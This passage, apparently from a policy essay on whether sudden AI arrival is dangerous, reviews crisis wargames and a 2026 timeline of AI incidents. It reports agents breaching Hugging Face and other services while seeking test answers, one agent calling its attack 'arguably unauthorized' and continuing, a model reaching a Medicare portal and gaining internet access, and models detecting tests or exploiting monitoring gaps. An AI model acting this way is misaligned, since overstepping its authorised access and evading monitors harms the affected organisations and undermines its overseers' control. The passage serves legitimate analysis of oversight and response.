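Such a briefing might still work less well than it did for the virus. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suspect theirs succeeded because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. An earlier study likewise found that living through Israel's hyperinflation in the early 1980s could make people more receptive to correction. AI progress may remain too abstract for most officials until its effects are close.

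### Deciding in a hurry

People who misread a growth curve lose warning time. The third premise of the argument concerns what they do once little time is left. This can be measured clearly in chess, because a computer can grade every move. *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (Chabris and Hearst, 2003) used a chess program to count the blunders of 23 grandmasters in hundreds of serious games. The same players made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in rapid games than in slow games.

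Even great expertise therefore does not fully make up for lost thinking time. But the comparison used existing games, so something else about rapid events, such as lower prestige, might explain part of the difference. Chess players also know the rules, have practised for years and decide alone. A government facing human-level AI for the first time would have none of these advantages, so haste might do more damage, although handing some of the work to advisers and machines might reduce it.

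### Intelligence Rising

Exercises come closer to the real problem, because players must reach agreement in a situation they have never faced. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Its designers had held 30 events by the time *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) appeared, which recommends the method for exploring plausible futures and finding critical decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 later games, which took almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024.

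Most games had 8 to 12 players, although five at conferences had between 20 and 60. At least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents two years. On each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to use its AI research capacity without knowing what the others have chosen. It can also keep its own choices secret. Research moves the teams up through four levels of technology, and the last includes human-level AI. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

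In most games the companies advanced faster than the governments could respond. Government players mainly dealt with problems that existing products had already caused. Some were still working on misinformation while the companies were close to the highest level. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes shifted their attention elsewhere in later turns.

Company players spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a chance to delay to the team about to deploy the most advanced AI. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to delay, although many players knew the risks well.

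Governments often began negotiating only near the end of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that, under this time pressure, governments usually failed to find terms that both states could accept. Even when players drafted an agreement, someone often broke it, and cyberattacks or military conflict followed in the closing minutes. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players had the best chance of a good outcome when they recognised the problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict checks on compliance. Pausing to verify safety before reaching human-level AI also often helped.

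These results fit the third premise, but they cannot show that haste caused the failures. Teams that negotiate late may be the ones that trust each other least, and they might have failed even with more time. Players also know that the session is about to end. A team that breaks a treaty on the last turn doesn't have to deal with its victims afterwards, so betrayal is more tempting than it would be for a real government.

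Governments were slow in the game partly because of its rules. The designers made technology advance faster than their own median forecasts, partly so that players would take rapid progress seriously, and they had companies race ahead unless governments intervened. However, real AI progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to the designers' forecasts.

Records of the games are also sparse. Facilitators completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Three facilitators had also helped design the game and had judged the players' actions. They later listed the patterns they had noticed, and a fourth researcher helped them group the lists. Most of their statements about what players "usually" did are therefore impressions rather than counts. The finding that no team delayed deployment is more reliable, because an exception would have been easy to remember.

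### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story was written one period at a time, then discarded and started again. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and has three main decision points.

| Time in the story | Decision | Choice |
|---|---|---|
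| Early 2027 | How to respond after China steals a leading model | The American government tightens the company's security and approves cyberattacks on the Chinese project |
| Mid-2027 | Whether to sell the company's best system | The company sells a smaller one and keeps the best for its own research |
| October 2027 | Whether to keep using a system that may be working against its makers | "Race" ending: continue. "Slowdown" ending: restrict the system and bring in outside researchers |

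A small committee of company leaders and officials makes the final decision. The evidence against the system is alarming but not conclusive, and a Chinese competitor is close behind. If they continue, AI eventually takes over and kills almost everyone. If they slow down, people keep control of AI, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

The story shows how response time can disappear even when the people in charge see the danger, but not which choice real leaders would make. The writers added the slowdown ending afterwards to depict a more hopeful outcome, so the existence of two endings does not mean they are equally likely. In the late stages of Intelligence Rising, no team made a comparable choice to hold back for safety.

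The dates aren't a typical forecast either. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's notes that it roughly follows the course they thought most likely, but that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. Even the most likely year can have much less than a 50 percent chance.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs shorter exercises that begin when a crisis is already under way. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. A session usually lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who act as senior security officials advising the American president. They get no preparation, and the situation changes between the first and second turns. RAND has used a similar format with European officials. The table covers 23 sessions from four published reports.

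| Scenario | Sessions | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 in all | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Usual format | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in 12 months, then an American company claims to have reached it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |
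| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 in each | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then an equally capable model with few safeguards appears |

In the first of these scenarios, players' decisions depended on who they thought was responsible for the cyberattack (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). If China had launched it, players wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed players towards more aggressive responses.

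The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In every session they also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they did not know which systems were most at risk or how the government would coordinate a shutdown with the companies that ran them. In two sessions they disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought this could help, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

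Similar gaps appeared in table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. In the scenario, their government had funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

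*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players in the Chinese programme scenario gave different advice depending on how long they thought the government had to act, even though they all had the same information. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Players more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Believing that time is short could therefore lead a government to remove useful checks just as easily when the belief is false.

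*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players still disagreed on some questions after learning more about the crisis. They disputed whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made existing dangers worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They nevertheless gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

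The method is well suited to finding missing plans. In the rogue-AI exercises, notetakers recorded the discussion, and RAND analysts later searched the notes for the judgments, capabilities and plans that players needed. If experienced officials cannot name a shutdown plan, a government can check whether one exists and write one if not. But the organisers set out to identify missing capabilities, so a long list of them is unsurprising. The players' choices are also a weak guide to what a real cabinet would do, because only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials and most of the rest were analysts.

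The exercises provide no evidence of how likely these crises are. RAND's designers decided that rogue agents would spread around the world within a week, and repeating the exercise would not show how probable that is. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises also cannot show how often governments would fail, because players get two hours, no notice and a deliberately difficult crisis.

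### Testing whether preparation helps

A modified exercise could test the third premise more directly. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating their scenario with players who can quickly trace the attack or who have a response plan. If organisers randomly assigned groups to these conditions, and outside judges rated the decisions without knowing which groups had the plan, any difference in the ratings would show how much preparation improved decisions within the game.

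This would take far more sessions than RAND has held for any scenario in the table. Suppose 40 percent of unprepared groups and 70 percent of prepared groups make a sound decision. By the usual statistical standards, organisers would need about 42 groups of each kind, or 84 sessions in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large difference. At 12 players per session, that is about a thousand people. At the rate of RAND's first 52 sessions, the test would take a little over a year and a half.

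## The record of 2026: responses to unexpected AI capabilities and conduct

Companies and governments had to respond to several surprises in 2026. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training, and companies restricted, suspended or shelved new models. The dates of these events show how long each stage of a response took, but there was no prepared group to compare with an unprepared one.

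| What happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned of it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic halts some tests and pauses some training for several weeks |
| 13 May: OpenAI agents use Hugging Face accounts and probe the site | Part of it by 26 August | 26 August in part, the rest later from an independent researcher | OpenAI privately notifies Hugging Face |
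| 18 June: an OpenAI model reaches non-public data on an Australian Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September (the government) | OpenAI apologises and Australia sets up a task force |
| 11 to 13 July: OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July, link to the breach on 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (the public) | OpenAI shuts down the model and pauses some training for two weeks |
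| 20 September: an OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days |

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI states in its incident report that its agents ran code on 41 of the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform where researchers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

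Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had been attacked, apparently by an AI agent, but it did not know whose. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen login credentials. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that the two cases were probably connected. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

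The agents worked much faster than the people responding to them. On 11 July they obtained confidential credentials at 04:38 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. On 19 July OpenAI's alert sounded at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between the alert and the response, agents gained administrator access to a group of linked computers that OpenAI used for research.

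OpenAI took several more days to shut down the model. It ended all training and use of the model on 25 July and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. The second shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the machines and had strong reasons to act quickly.

### Signs before the breach

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The breach of Hugging Face began four days later.

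According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' messages or did not understand them. As a result, what the May team saw about six weeks before the breach gave OpenAI no extra warning time. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

Outsiders later found more of these signs. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the site as early as 13 May. Other researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents had been looking for a way in, but saw no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the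 activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described, and the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

OpenAI's plan after the breach included deciding which kinds of misbehaviour staff must report upwards and who has the authority to stop a test. Players in RAND's rogue-AI exercise had run into a similar gap. A company can settle such questions in a few weeks, and OpenAI could have done so before July.

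OpenAI also set itself a much faster standard, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the systems it monitors. A response within an hour would have come well within the eleven and a half hours of 11 July. But on 27 June the monitoring tool worked and people misjudged the alert, so the most useful part of the new standard may be that staff should pause activity when in doubt.

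### Whether people or the agents were to blame

The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports two views of the hacking. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to describing it as AI acting on its own. He noted that people had decided to switch off certain safeguards, and argued that the system had followed its instructions, which asked for complex attacks. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University instead said it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking.

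OpenAI's published records support part of each view. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and the agents carried on, so they were doing more than following orders. But OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer when a model took the same test with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Cools's point therefore matters for preparation, because a company can change its decisions about safeguards far more quickly than it can solve alignment. Christiano, who thinks the attack resembled an attempted takeover, would worry that such measures stop working as models improve.

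### What outside reviewers could see

At first the public learned little except that the breach had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided questions about it the day before, saying the company was still investigating.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after it first admitted responsibility. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, released a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

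Most of the agents' attack happened that week, but OpenAI made almost none of its important decisions then. The observation in May, the alert of 27 June, the handling of the outage and the response from 19 July all came before or after it. The outside analysis could therefore help people understand how the agents behaved, but the account of how OpenAI missed the signs came mainly from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal

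On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model was searching for answers during an evaluation and reached no personal health records. The company found the incident in August while reviewing past training after the Hugging Face breach. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by e-mailing a publicly listed address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes this delay.

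Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) covers documents, presented in Canberra on 23 November, that show how long each stage of the delay lasted. OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. Another four weeks passed before the e-mail. Officials saw the message the next day, but the Prime Minister's office heard of it only nine days after it arrived.

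Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and that it had learned to report even partial information. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

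The Australian government is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A short reporting deadline could have removed most of the four weeks between the log entry and the e-mail. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, when the company had not yet noticed the incident. An agreed contact point and a rule for passing on urgent messages might have prevented the nine-day delay inside the government without a new law.

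### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that they dated back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest incident three to four months after it happened. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

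The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's admission. A public failure at one company gives its competitors a reason to search their own records and may make them less embarrassed to admit what they find. If that happened here, much of the disclosure in the summer of 2026 depended on Hugging Face noticing that it was under attack.

### Models that companies held back

In April Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which soon reached the limit of what METR could measure. Giving a powerful model to a few organisations first can let them fix weaknesses before potential attackers have a similar model. By August both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A restricted release gives more time to prepare only until a competitor releases an equally capable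 model.

Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch in June. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, so a mistaken release is easier to reverse than if anyone could download and keep the model. But suspending a model cannot undo what users have already done with it. An updated version, Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its Astra models might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only in February. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had to revise these rules while deciding what to do with Astra.

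OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after that conclusion, so the finding delayed the release by weeks at most. Because of the finding, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use the model's full abilities.

The second surprise was a model's conduct. OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. No team in the Intelligence Rising games held back a model in this way, but OpenAI already had a leading product on sale and was under close scrutiny after two months of bad publicity. A company that shelves a public release can also still use the model internally.

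### Training pauses

The AI companies themselves ordered every pause in training. OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face breach by stopping its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited version of this work fairly quickly and then reviewed the rest case by case.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The announcement gives no start or end date and does not name the person who made the decision. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs, and restarted on 28 August.

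Axios reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. So the two companies' responses were closer than their public statements had suggested.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model took advantage of a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This broader pause covered training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. To check its repairs, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found new weaknesses, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that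 agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in a post titled *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Until then, outsiders had no official word that the pause was over. Anyone relying on the pause for extra time would have counted on 33 days instead of 11, and a rival company or government could not have used it as a basis for slowing down too.

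OpenAI did not need outside approval to restart frontier training. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this.

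OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. That was enough time to isolate computers and repair software, but it would not have been enough to devise a new safety test, which took 18 months in the earlier example, or to pass a law based on one. The pauses ended when the company judged its systems secure enough. Computer security is the part of the problem that engineers can fix fastest, but keeping an agent inside a sealed system does not make it aligned.

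### How quickly governments acted

The table shows the time between 21 July, when OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, and each of the main responses. The government measures also had other causes, so the figures can be used to compare how quickly the responses came, but they don't show what caused them.

| Event | Date | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends training and use of the model responsible | 25 July 2026 | 4 |
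| The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose AI | 2 August 2026 | 12 |
| OpenAI announces its first training pause | 18 August 2026 | 28 |
| OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports | 26 August 2026 | 36 |
| The United States announces an AI dialogue with China | 25 September 2026 | 66 |
| Six companies sign the White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 70 |
| An Australian inquiry questions OpenAI | 6 October 2026 | 77 |
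| First postponed EU duties for high-risk AI begin | 2 December 2027 | 499 |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, but only because lawmakers had started years before. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law took effect in stages from August 2024. The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. This is the clearest case in 2026 of preparation that began before the warning. However, the law is hard to apply to an unreleased model in an internal test, because it was written mainly about products on the market.

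The same law's duties for high-risk AI were postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 by an amendment that took effect on 27 July, *The National Law Review* reported. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit, so they would not have prevented any of the breaches even on the original schedule. The amendment took effect six days after OpenAI's admission, but the timing was a coincidence, since the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. The amendment also banned AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

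The American response was quicker but much weaker. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but no penalty. The signatories agreed only ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, partly because nobody had to give anything up.

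The accord could still make compulsory audits quicker to set up later if auditors start learning how the companies operate, because a legislature would then have trained people and tested methods to build on. The auditors will learn much less if the companies choose narrow terms of reference, as OpenAI did for the review of the July breach.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *Axios* reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help in a case like RAND's rogue-AI scenario, in which players did not know whether China or an uncontrolled system had attacked them. But a denial from Beijing would not settle the question, because an attacker would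 also deny responsibility. Leaders would need a way to check it, and neither announcement provided for inspections.

After a breach of at least five federal and state websites, Australia set up a task force, began reviewing the security of its government systems and examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. Governments that had suffered no known breach had less reason to act, though they may have been just as exposed.

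### Weighing the responses

On a pessimistic reading, 2026 supports the argument about sudden arrival. OpenAI had signs of trouble for weeks and restarted the tests that led to the breach. It rewrote its safety rules afterwards and took four weeks to tell a foreign government about an intrusion it already knew of. No binding law stopped or delayed any model. All this happened with systems that people could still switch off, and in computer security, where organisations have decades of practice at handling incidents.

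There is also good evidence for the optimistic reading. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its responsibility a day after discovering it, and gave up training time in a competitive market. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for further cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators gain that access even if the companies' motive was to avoid regulation.

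OpenAI also seems to have become faster at responding. In the summer, it decided to shut down the hacking test 22 days after the alert of 27 June, with only a short interruption to the test after the outage. In September, it began a general pause on the day of the incident. This fits the third premise, that experience and preparation improve decisions. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because the September incident was smaller and happened when everyone was already watching for problems.

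The two readings differ partly because they concern different stages of the response. Once leaders understood what had happened, they usually acted within hours or days. The long delays came earlier, when nobody had noticed the problem or those who had noticed did not tell the right people. For an event of this size, better detection and clearer reporting would have saved more time than faster decisions. This is less clearly true of laws, where most of the delay comes after the problem is recognized.

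The known incidents probably make response times look shorter than they are. An incident enters the record only when someone discovers it, so those that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, and anything it finds late in that search will have a longer delay than the 84 days of the Medicare case. Incident counts are also hard to compare. A company that finds 80 percent of its 100 incidents will report 80, while one that finds 20 percent of its 150 will report only 30. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

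Human-level AI had not clearly arrived by the end of 2026. The agents were very good at attacking computer systems, but companies could still cut off their access, replace stolen credentials and delete a model's working copies. The errors were therefore mostly reversible, and the year provides almost no evidence on whether people would recover from similar errors with a system more capable than themselves. It does provide a measured example of how long people have to respond to one kind of harm. They had less than twelve hours to respond to the agents on 11 July, but no one at OpenAI connected the agents with the breach until nine days later.

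## Would gradual arrival be safer?

Sudden arrival is a special danger only if gradual arrival would go better. The evidence so far mostly shows how people cope when time is short. Writers disagree sharply about what people would do if they had decades. Some expect institutions to adapt to AI as they adapted to electricity, while others think a slow transition could also end human dominance and that fewer people would object.

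### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that the transition will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work so that the products become useful. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so a sudden advance in a laboratory does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

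Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. Early figures for AI also suggest slow adoption. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

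Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors spotting the problem first.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution also protects people from misaligned AI. An organisation will not give a system important decisions until it has performed reliably on less important ones, so a system that badly misreads instructions should fail early, when little is at stake. This protection is weaker against a system that behaves differently when it detects a test, and OpenAI's Astra could reportedly detect tests about half the time. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and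 point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to help.

Some developments in 2026 support their view. In September Narayanan observed that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that those companies still need software engineers and the benefits to users remain unclear. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that when leading AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers they produced.

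But Narayanan and Kapoor have made their position more conditional. In their 2025 essay, they said their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through AI that improves itself. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In September he added that people keep control of AI partly because it still depends on them at many points, and that fully self-directed AI research could end this. By November Kapoor and colleagues were calling for "dramatic institutional change".

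They still expect slow adoption, but their reassurance about control now depends on people remaining part of AI research. The growth models predict that an intelligence explosion could occur once people are no longer needed for that research.

In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, Joanna Bryson (2026), a researcher in AI ethics and governance, predicted on 13 September that AI would not "launch" within six months. She considered elections, climate change and inequality more urgent, and blamed poor governance rather than AI for the world's main problems. The post gives no calculation to support the prediction, which extends only to March 2027 and does not rule out a takeoff later that year. Her examples also raise doubt about whether gradual arrival would be safer, because governments have known about climate change and inequality for decades without solving them.

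### Power could shift before the economy does

Slow adoption of AI by businesses offers little protection against attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change, so their case for managing misuse depends on defenders benefiting from AI at least as much as attackers do. They warn that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

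Military AI is another exception. The 2025 essay explicitly leaves it out because it involves secret capabilities and different pressures. This is a large omission for the argument about sudden arrival, because a state could gain a decisive advantage through AI weapons while its offices and shops worked much as before.

AI laboratories are a third place where power could shift early. A company can use a new system for its own research without persuading any customer to adopt it. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, makes a related objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

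The two groups agree about more than this dispute suggests. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an Asterisk essay written jointly with the *AI 2027* forecasters, states that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI" exists. If so, ordinary economic figures cannot show which group is right about what happens afterwards. In May 2026 American unemployment was below 5 percent and growth was about average, as both groups would expect before strong AGI, even if a takeoff were close.

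The early shift in power could still be limited. A laboratory needs chips, electricity and money from outside, and a superhuman design for a weapon is useless until someone builds it. These limits are weakest in computer networks, as the speed of the Hugging Face breach suggests.

### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI improves steadily, no company gets far ahead and no system turns against its owner.

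They argue that institutions serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people in less visible ways. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A company or government that neglected people's basic needs would eventually damage itself.

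AI could remove this dependence. Companies that replaced their staff with cheaper, faster AI would outcompete those that did not, and managers who checked every AI decision would lose business to those who checked fewer. As wages shrank relative to other income, ordinary customers would have less influence over what companies produced. Young people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, so employers would rely on AI even more.

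Governments would then collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect most citizens while buying the loyalty of elites and the army. AI could also replace the police and soldiers that rulers now depend on. Citizens might keep the right to vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring or weakening that right.

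Common remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could live comfortably without jobs. But they would then rely for that income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to make it easier to replace more workers.

Rapid economic growth could hide the change. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60. Output grows by 10 percent a year while workers' share falls by 2.5 percentage points a year.

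| Year | Total output | Workers' share | Total wages | All other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 161 | 47.5% | 76 | 85 |
| 10 | 259 | 35% | 91 | 169 |
| 13 | 345 | 27.5% | 95 | 250 |
| 20 | 673 | 10% | 67 | 605 |

Total wages rise for 13 years, but workers' share of income falls by more than half in that time. After 20 years, wages are still higher than at the start, but other income is about 15 times as high. A voter who judged the transition by wages would see little wrong until workers had lost most of their economic influence. With growth of only 2 percent a year, total wages would fall in the first year, and people would probably object much sooner.

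In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because every owner could still have a reason to replace people with AI.

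The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from analogy. Oil revenue does not always make a government unresponsive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although its government still needs its citizens to work. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, but no country has yet had a government that barely depends on them at all.

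### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of politics. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but not the opposition that would slow it. He thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and fight over it, as they have with earlier technologies.

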